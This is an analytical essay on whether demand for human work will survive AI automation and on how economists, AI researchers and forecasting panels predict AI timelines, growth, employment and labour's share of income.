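### Imas's relational sector

Imas's relational sector includes any work in which human involvement is part of the value, such as teaching, nursing, childcare, therapy and hospitality. He thinks these are better examples than singers. A doctor belongs to the sector if software does the paperwork and the diagnosis but patients will pay extra for a person to explain the result and support them. Imas expects spending and jobs to move into this sector as AI makes other goods cheap. He accepts that labour's share of income may fall, but argues that it will remain substantial.

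He opens with Starbucks, which tried to run its cafés with more automation and fewer workers, then reversed course and hired more baristas. Its chief executive said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and comfortable seats persuaded customers to stay. Only the notes require a person's attention, so the ceramic cups and seats may have mattered as much as the extra baristas.

In experiments by Alex Imas and Kristof Madarasz, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, couldn't have it. Imas argues that the desire to have what others can't is hard to satisfy because it depends on comparison with other people. In other experiments, by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44 percent, but that of an AI-generated print by only 21 percent.

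These results show that people value more than an object's appearance and that AI involvement can reduce its value, but not that total spending on human work will grow. A collector who pays 44 percent more for a unique print has less left for other things, possibly including other artists' work. Rarity also doesn't have to come from people, since owning a beachfront house also excludes everyone else.

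Imas's broader category makes a larger lasting role for labour plausible. He counts nearly 50 million Americans in relational sectors today. That figure covers whole jobs, however, and a nurse's job includes stocktaking and record-keeping that few patients would pay a person to do. The lasting part is the work customers would pay extra to have a person do, and nobody has measured that across the economy. "Substantial" is also vague. If labour's share fell from 60 to 15 percent, Imas could reasonably call what remained substantial, while Trammell could say that most of it had gone.

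### What the spending of the rich can show

Imas points out that the top fifth of American households by income spends about 4.3 times as much in total as the bottom fifth, and the gap is larger for categories such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Billionaires buy handmade clothes and employ personal chefs, and perhaps the rest of us will too if we become that rich.

The comparison between fifths covers a narrow range, since an increase of 4.3 times is about two doublings and a hundredfold rise is more than six and a half. Including billionaires extends the range, but they live in an economy where almost everyone else earns ordinary wages. A billionaire can afford twenty household staff because each costs so little relative to his or her income. If everyone were that rich, there would still be only about one worker per person, and wages would rise until most people went without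 staff. Total spending on human services could rise or fall, depending on how sharply customers cut back when prices rise, as Ray and Mookherjee's condition on demand implies.

New goods create a further problem, which Trammell's model can illustrate. Suppose machine-made goods rise fivefold while N stays at 10. The average person then spends about half of their budget on human services. Someone with less than 38 percent of the average budget buys none, while the very richest spend about five sixths of their budgets on them. This pattern would suggest that the average share will rise with further growth. But if inventors then raise N tenfold while the quantity of machine-made goods doubles, the average share falls to about 1 percent. The comparison between rich and poor correctly described how people with different budgets chose among the same goods, but it didn't account for the new goods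 available to the next generation.

Something similar seems to have happened in the United States. Trammell and Imas both cite a 2023 study in which the economist Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods that take a lot of labour to produce. Yet labour's share of income fell as the country got richer. Hubmer attributes this to technology that made production more capital-intensive, and Trammell reads it as new, more automated varieties replacing old ones. Imas takes the same study to show that demand for labour-intensive goods remains strong even while technology pushes labour's share down. Both readings are possible, but the study is evidence against predicting labour's future share from what rich people buy today.

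In an exchange below Imas's essay, Trammell argued that what the medieval rich bought would have been an equally poor guide to what middle-class Americans buy. Imas replied that medieval buyers had no automated alternatives, while today's rich can choose from a huge range of machine-made goods and still favour human-made ones.

A rich person who buys a handmade suit has turned down a good machine-made one, so the purchase suggests a preference for human work. Paying a nanny shows only that parents want someone to look after their toddler, because no machine can do it yet. Much of the relational sector also lacks a machine alternative, so spending there doesn't show whether buyers would still choose a person if they had one.

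### A taste for people or a shortage of machines

Labour could have kept its share of income even if people had no taste for human company. In a model by Struck and Velic (2019), people buy more sophisticated goods as they get richer, and automating their production takes higher-quality machines. These machines remain scarce as the economy grows, so labour keeps a substantial share of income despite centuries of automation. If AI made them abundant, labour's share would lose this support.

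Both explanations predict the historical move from farms to factories to services, so that history gives little reason to favor one over the other. Another decade of growing employment in nursing wouldn't help much either if robots are still bad at nursing. To tell the explanations apart, a forecaster needs cases in which machines can already do the work well, or in which their ability is changing quickly.

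| Observation | If buyers want people | If machines were just not good enough |
|---|---|---|
| Price premium for a person where a machine does equally good work | Persists | Shrinks towards zero |
| Use of AI tutors and companions by people who can easily afford human ones | Mostly adds to human services | Replaces them |
| Spending on human services when wages rise and good machine alternatives exist | Holds up or rises | Falls |

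Chess is one of the few clear cases of demand for human work outlasting automation. Programs have been stronger than the best humans for about two decades, yet audiences still prefer human players. But contests between people are an unusually favourable case for human work, and they require very few workers per viewer.

James Riley and Simon Friis of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 people about automating 940 occupations. According to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, Americans accepted automation in about 30 percent of occupations with today's AI, and in 58 percent when they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a person. Opposition therefore ended in two fifths of the occupations that people initially opposed automating, which suggests that much of it was about quality and cost. Harvard D3, a research institute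 at the university, reports that resistance didn't change for a small group of occupations that includes clergy, childcare workers and therapists.

Respondents gave those answers without having to pay for what they said they preferred, and someone who objects to robot clergy may rarely go to church. Imas has proposed a better test, in which researchers offer people versions of a service that differ only in which tasks a person does, and measure how much more they will pay to have a person do each task. The machine version would have to be as good as the human one, or the premium would partly reflect a difference in quality. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with the same people after a year or two, in case a preference for humans reflects unfamiliarity with AI.

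AI companions could provide evidence sooner. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, a 2026 paper on human-made work, acknowledges that people form emotional bonds with systems such as Replika. But it distinguishes companionship where no person was available from the work of a professional who chooses to be there and is accountable for the result. If the distinction holds, people with ready access to a good therapist should keep paying for one as the AI versions improve. If they switch to AI instead, humans may have kept doing even work that seems to depend on a human relationship mainly because there was no alternative.

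As Patel points out, none of these tests can measure demand for products that don't exist yet. A lasting premium for human teachers would show that people prefer them to machine teachers, but not how much families would still spend on teaching if machines offered extra decades of healthy life. Following households with the same inflation-adjusted income over many years would help. Trammell's account gains support if they spend a smaller fraction on human services each time a major new product appears, and Imas's does if that fraction holds steady through several such products. Researchers would have to separate the human part of each service from the rest, because a hospital bill can rise while the time patients spend with nurses falls.

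## How forecasters move from trends to endpoints

Researchers have not yet run most of these tests of demand, but forecasters already make numerical predictions about the future of work. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most detailed sets. Its survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took about eight hours to complete, covered 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public.

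Participants forecast the American economy twice over. One set of forecasts allowed for everything they expected to happen. For the other, they assumed in turn that each of three descriptions of AI in 2030 had come true:

- Slow progress: AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
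- Moderate progress: AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
- Rapid progress: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and research that used to take years takes months or days.

An ability counts only if AI can exercise it as cheaply and reliably as people can. Participants could still assume that laws, habits or technical problems would delay its use.

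On average, economists gave a 39 percent probability to slow progress, 47 percent to moderate progress and 14 percent to rapid progress. But their median forecast for growth in the late 2020s was 2.5 percent a year, barely above the current 2.4 percent, and the other groups gave almost the same figure. The groups' forecasts for 2050 differ more. The table combines the two groups of AI experts, as Karger and colleagues mostly do. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 percent.

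| Group | Growth in 2050, all things considered | Growth in 2050 after rapid progress | Participation in 2050 after rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 57.7% |

If progress is rapid, machines would be capable of nearly full automation by 2030, yet the median economist expects growth of only 3.5 percent twenty years later. Weak links could explain part of this, because machines that surpass people at most tasks may still fail at some essential ones. In their written explanations, economists more often cited delays. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and they expected shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population and trade wars to hold growth back. Such delays are a better reason to expect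 ordinary growth in 2030 than in 2050.

The medians also leave out a lot of uncertainty. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' 80 percent ranges for 2050 after rapid progress as 1 to 7 percent for growth and 45.5 to 61 percent for participation. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants' forecasts may have stayed too close to past data because the survey displayed those data prominently beside each question. Only a small fraction of the invited economists replied, including just two from the list of especially well-known economists.

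### What economists disagree about

Cunningham (2025) argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variation in economists' forecasts. To draw a growth rate at random from their survey, we pick a level of AI progress according to its average probability, then an economist, then a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible. These draws vary for four reasons, and their variance (the average squared distance from the mean) can be split among the four.

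| Source of variation | Growth in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what a given level of AI would do to the economy | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists disagree about what a given level of AI would do | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each economist is unsure how capable AI will be | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists disagree about how capable AI will be | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation in the growth forecasts for 2030 is uncertainty. Of what remains, disagreement about AI's economic effects is about fifty times as large as disagreement about its capabilities, so Karger and colleagues reject Cunningham's claim.

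The ratio of fifty depends on how much economists think AI will affect growth. The survey's figures imply that they expect rapid progress to add about one percentage point to growth by 2030. An economist at the 25th percentile gives rapid progress a 6.7 percent chance and one at the 75th gives it 20 percent, so their disagreement changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. If both expected rapid progress to bring 30 percent annual growth, the same disagreement would change expected growth by more than 3 points. Disagreement about AI's pace looks negligible largely because the economists agree that its pace has little effect on growth.

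The method also treats slow and moderate progress as a single case, because participants gave full ranges only for rapid progress and for their overall forecast. When one economist expects slow progress and another expects moderate progress, the method counts their disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. This can't explain much of the result, though. The median growth forecasts are 2.0 percent for slow progress and 2.6 percent for moderate progress, so economists at the 25th and 75th percentiles in the probability they give slow progress would differ by only about a quarter of a point for this reason. Their typical disagreement about economic effects is 0.6 points. Karger and colleagues add that two people who both assume rapid progress may be picturing different machines, especially different robots.

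A later survey fits Cunningham's view better. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared American adults with staff at Anthropic. Of the adults, 39 percent expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of the staff. More than half of the staff, but only 5 percent of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current job by then. People who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and this link was about equally strong in both groups. The groups therefore seem to disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do.

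Both results can be right, because Karger and colleagues analyzed disagreement within a group of economists, while Sacher and colleagues compared an AI company's staff with everyone else. The staff may know more about coming models, but people who already expected a lot from AI are also more likely to work there. Similar views on unemployment don't show that the two groups agree about growth or income shares.

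The economists' forecasts also imply that growth statistics are weak evidence about AI. They put average growth in the late 2020s at about 3.4 percent with rapid progress and 2.4 percent without it, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 1.4 points. Suppose both distributions are normal and growth turns out to be 2.5 percent. An economist who began with a 14 percent probability of rapid progress should lower it only to about 9 percent. Growth of 5 percent, far more than most forecasters expect, should raise it to about 33 percent.

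### Every task or every occupation

The date AI researchers expect for the endpoint changes by decades depending on how a survey words it. Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls high-level machine intelligence. It has also asked when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labour. For both questions, it tells researchers to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service.

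*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the results up to 2023. AI Impacts ran a newer wave in December 2024 and presents it in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The dates below for that wave come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

| Survey | Even chance that machines can do every task | Even chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
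|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore almost coincide. Grace and colleagues say they don't know why the dates are further apart.

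Researchers were explicitly told to ignore adoption when they forecast the full automation of labour, so the time firms take to adopt new machines does not explain their later date. That popular explanation would justify a later date if the question had used the description in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, which treats full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

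The order of the questions may matter more. Before asking researchers for a date for all occupations, AI Impacts asked them about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate is thinking about what could hold up full automation, while someone asked directly about "every task" may picture a very capable machine without going through the tasks. If this is the reason, the later date for occupations comes from more careful reasoning. It could also come from a failure of imagination, because people asked about a particular job may picture today's machines doing it.

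Trammell and Patel supported their premise with the 2023 survey's date for occupations, just after 2100. The same survey's date for tasks was 2047, more than 50 years earlier.

Researchers' forecasts depend on how the question describes the endpoint, which shouldn't happen if they are following a trend to its end. In 2023, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the forecast date by 69 years. By comparison, the date for tasks moved by only 13 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The answer format also affects the forecast. On the 2023 task question, researchers who named a year for a given probability put an even chance 17 years away, while those who named a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

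The changes between surveys are more trustworthy than the dates, because AI Impacts has kept much of the wording the same. Since 2022, the forecast date has moved 18 years earlier for tasks and 66 years earlier for occupations. This is good evidence that researchers have become more optimistic about AI's abilities, but much weaker evidence for any particular year.

AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* combines the task and occupation questions into one estimate, partly because others have reported the task date far more often than the occupation date. Combining them prevents a writer from picking whichever date suits the argument. But it doesn't resolve the contradiction between the two dates, and a forecaster who plans around a year between them is relying on a date that neither question produced.

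### How much distance remains

Grace and colleagues also obtained a date by extending a trend. They asked researchers how far their own area of AI had moved toward human-level performance since they began working in it. If someone has worked for 10 years and thinks the area has covered a third of the distance in that time, the rest should take another 20 years at that pace. The median answer implied 19 more years, compared with 24 from the direct question about tasks and 93 from the direct question about occupations.

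Ege Erdil rejects this kind of inference in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. He objects to treating rapid recent progress as a sign that little work remains. He still expects virtually all jobs to be automated, as he and two co-writers said in the Mechanize essay. But predicting the date requires knowing both the speed of progress and how much is left to do, and the researchers in the survey had to guess how much was left.

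Such guesses tend to be too low if the endpoint turns out to be further away than it looked, as often seems to happen in AI. Machines master a skill that looked like most of a job, and people then notice how much of the job it left out. Anthropic's research is a recent example. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI's share of the code the company approved rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. But AI was completing only 1 percent of the company's research and development work with no more than high-level supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. Anyone who thought AI research was mainly writing code would have expected it to be nearly automated by May.

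Suppose a job seems to require 20 skills, and machines have 10 of them and master 2 more each year. A forecaster would expect machines to be able to do the whole job in 5 years. But if people also discover one overlooked skill each year, the gap shrinks by only one skill a year, and machines need 10 years. If people discover two a year, the gap stays at 10 skills and machines never become able to do the whole job. For the first 5 years, a chart of skills mastered would look the same in all three cases.

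The AI Impacts surveys contain some evidence that forecast dates recede. Of 18 milestones that researchers dated in 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys. Researchers put the endpoint for occupations 120 years away in 2016 and 142 years away in 2022, despite six years of progress. But the estimate then fell to 93 years in 2023 and 74 in 2024, much faster than the passage of time alone would explain.

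Sceptics themselves sometimes change what counts as doing the whole job, by deciding that whatever AI has just learned was never important. A list of tasks fixed in advance prevents this. For example, the best score on the Remote Labor Index, which uses a fixed set of projects, has risen from 2.5 to 41.3 percent. But a fixed list leaves out whatever people overlooked when they made it, so the known requirements of the whole job may still grow while the list stays the same.

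Progress since 2025 has weakened the case for a wait of several decades more than it has weakened Erdil's objection. A rise from 1 to 26 percent of research work in five months would be surprising if automating such work were still decades away. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* argues that even full automation of AI research within a few years is a serious possibility. It also argues that AI research may be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, it has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data about how their own staff work. For the same reasons, progress in automating AI research is a poor guide to how far nursing or construction is from being automated.

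Expert panels have been too cautious about AI's near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports how its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel expected AI to perform on a hard programming benchmark. The median expert expected the best score to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent at the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on one quarter's set of problems, though later sets may be harder.

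The panel made a similar error in spring 2026 with a test by METR, which measures AI by how long its tasks take human experts. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median expert forecast that AI would manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80 percent success by the end of the year. METR published a result of 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts also gave 2030 as the year by which AI would have an even chance of managing 8-hour tasks, which is less than one and a half doublings from METR's result.

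The same experts nonetheless expect artificial general intelligence to be far off. They gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it exists. Assuming that happens, their median date was 2050. Their definition requires AI to outperform 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. AI could meet this definition while the economy still had many weak links.

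Another group forecast benchmark scores more accurately and expects the endpoint much sooner. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, participants in a 2025 survey were about right on benchmark scores but underestimated AI companies' revenue. Their median date for AI that beats people at every cognitive task was 2030. The AI Futures Project uses the word "naively" to introduce the inference that their good benchmark forecasts are a reason to trust that date.

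The record is some evidence in their favour, since people who expect human-level AI in 2030 should also expect high scores before then. But someone could have forecast the same scores for 2025 while expecting human-level AI only in 2050. A good one-year forecast shows that the forecaster judged the pace of progress about right, but Erdil's objection is about how much progress is still needed. A fairer test would be to take people who made equally good benchmark forecasts but chose different dates for human-level AI, and compare how well they predict measures of finished work.

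### Employment figures that different camps extrapolate

American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to the trade publication HRD America. Forecasters who expect AI to change work slowly can extrapolate from this figure, while those who expect rapid change can point to young workers. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* reports that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20 percent since 2024, while the number of older developers has kept growing. In 2025, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford estimated a 13 percent relative decline in employment for that age group across the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, they put the gap between these young workers and their peers at 19 percent.

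The unemployment rate is little help in telling the two camps apart. In Karger and colleagues' survey, the median economist expects it to be 5 percent in 2030 if AI progress is slow or moderate, and only 6 percent if progress is rapid. The rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work, which is one reason Karger and colleagues prefer the labor force participation rate.

A low rate counts against the most dramatic forecasts. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, output grows by 15 percent a year, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. In their modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. The November figure shows that nothing like the extreme outcome has happened yet, but the scenarios diverge mostly after 2027.

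The gap among young workers is a more sensitive measure, and it has grown. It could be the first stage of a decline that later reaches older workers, or only a change in how firms hire beginners. Karger and colleagues cite two reasons for caution. Davis (2026) finds that employment in highly exposed sectors has lagged since late 2022 but that wages there haven't fallen, and Gimbel and colleagues (2025) find that the mix of occupations has been broadly stable. If young workers' losses were spreading, employment of people in their thirties in the same occupations should weaken next, but it hasn't among software developers.

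Managers expect AI to affect their firms more over the next three years than it has so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. Over the next three, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent on average. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. Neither group was extrapolating from the past three years, when most firms reported no effect. The executives may know about plans that haven't yet affected the figures, or they may be repeating what they have read about AI.

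### Four forecasts of the labour share

Forecasters use several methods to get from figures like these to an endpoint. The methods are easiest to compare when they forecast the same quantity, such as labour's share of American income. The starting values differ slightly because the sources define the share differently.

| Method | Result for labour's share | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend since 2000 | About 43 percent in 2050 | The causes of the decline persist at their present strength |
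| Combine forecasts for each level of AI progress | 50 percent in 2050 | The probabilities and the predicted effects are both right |
| Weight Jones and Tonetti's three cases equally | 0, 64 or 100 percent in the end, with an average of 55 | One of the cases is right, and each is equally likely |
| Reason back from an assumed share of 5 percent in 2050 | A fall of about 2 points a year from now on | The economy reaches the assumed endpoint on time |

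Extending the trend requires the least judgement and is easy to check. It is hard to improve on over a few years, because the causes of a slow decline seldom disappear suddenly. Extending it over 24 years assumes that imports, market power and automation will all keep contributing to the decline in the same proportions. The method also cannot predict a break in the trend, so in 1910 it would have missed the coming fall in the number of American horses.

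A conditional forecast separates what AI will be able to do from how that would affect the economy. The economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected labour's share in 2050 to be 52 percent after slow progress, 50 percent after moderate progress and 45 percent after rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the probability of each scenario gives 50 percent, the same as their overall forecast, so the economists were at least consistent. An economist who later becomes sure of rapid progress can move to 45 percent without redoing the economics. The separation also helps locate errors. When the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel answered similar questions in February 2026, it thought rapid progress more likely than the earlier participants had, but its economic forecasts were hardly different.

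Survey figures sometimes measure something other than what readers assume. In the panel's first report, a figure of 23 percent looked like the chance of rapid progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the Forecasting Research Institute reworded this after a critic objected. It now states that the average expert expects 23 percent of panellists to choose the rapid description as the closest match. That is very different from a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If everyone were certain that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid description, the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

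People's growth forecasts may also depend on whether they predict growth directly or a model derives it from their expectations of AI. The public in Karger and colleagues' survey expected growth of 2.4 percent a year in the late 2020s, with no acceleration. Korinek and colleagues instead asked American adults what they expected of AI and fed the answers into their model. The median answers matched a scenario in which AI raises output by 8 percent by 2030, or about 2 extra points of growth a year if the gain comes over four years. The comparison is rough because the surveys had different participants and questions, but it suggests that many people's expectations of AI imply far more economic change than they predict when asked about growth directly. Either they doubt that AI's abilities will spread as the model assumes, or they haven't worked out the consequences of their own expectations.

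Weighting several models makes sense when a forecaster doesn't know which is right. She can adjust the weights as data arrive, but Jones and Tonetti's three cases start out so alike that the weights would stay almost unchanged for decades. The average is also misleading here, because a labour share of 55 percent looks reassuringly close to today's but combines cases in which workers end up with nothing, 64 percent and everything. She should report all three outcomes and their probabilities, since none of the models produces the average.

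A forecaster can reason backward by assuming an endpoint and working out what would have to happen first. For labour's share to reach 5 percent by 2050, it would have to fall about five times as fast as it has since 2000, or by more than 4 percentage points a year if the faster fall doesn't begin until 2040. The forecaster can turn such requirements into indicators to watch, much as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab chose indicators for its Transformation Tracker. Each year without a faster fall makes a 5 percent share by 2050 less likely, though the share may still reach that level later.

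Reasoning back from an assumed endpoint provides no evidence for that endpoint. A forecaster can do it as neatly from a labour share of 5 percent in 2050 as from one of 60 percent, and a vivid account of the steps can make either seem more probable than it is. The method is most useful when she does it for both and looks for the earliest year in which the two paths would have to differ. If that year is 2045, she won't be able to tell from the next decade's data which path the economy is on.
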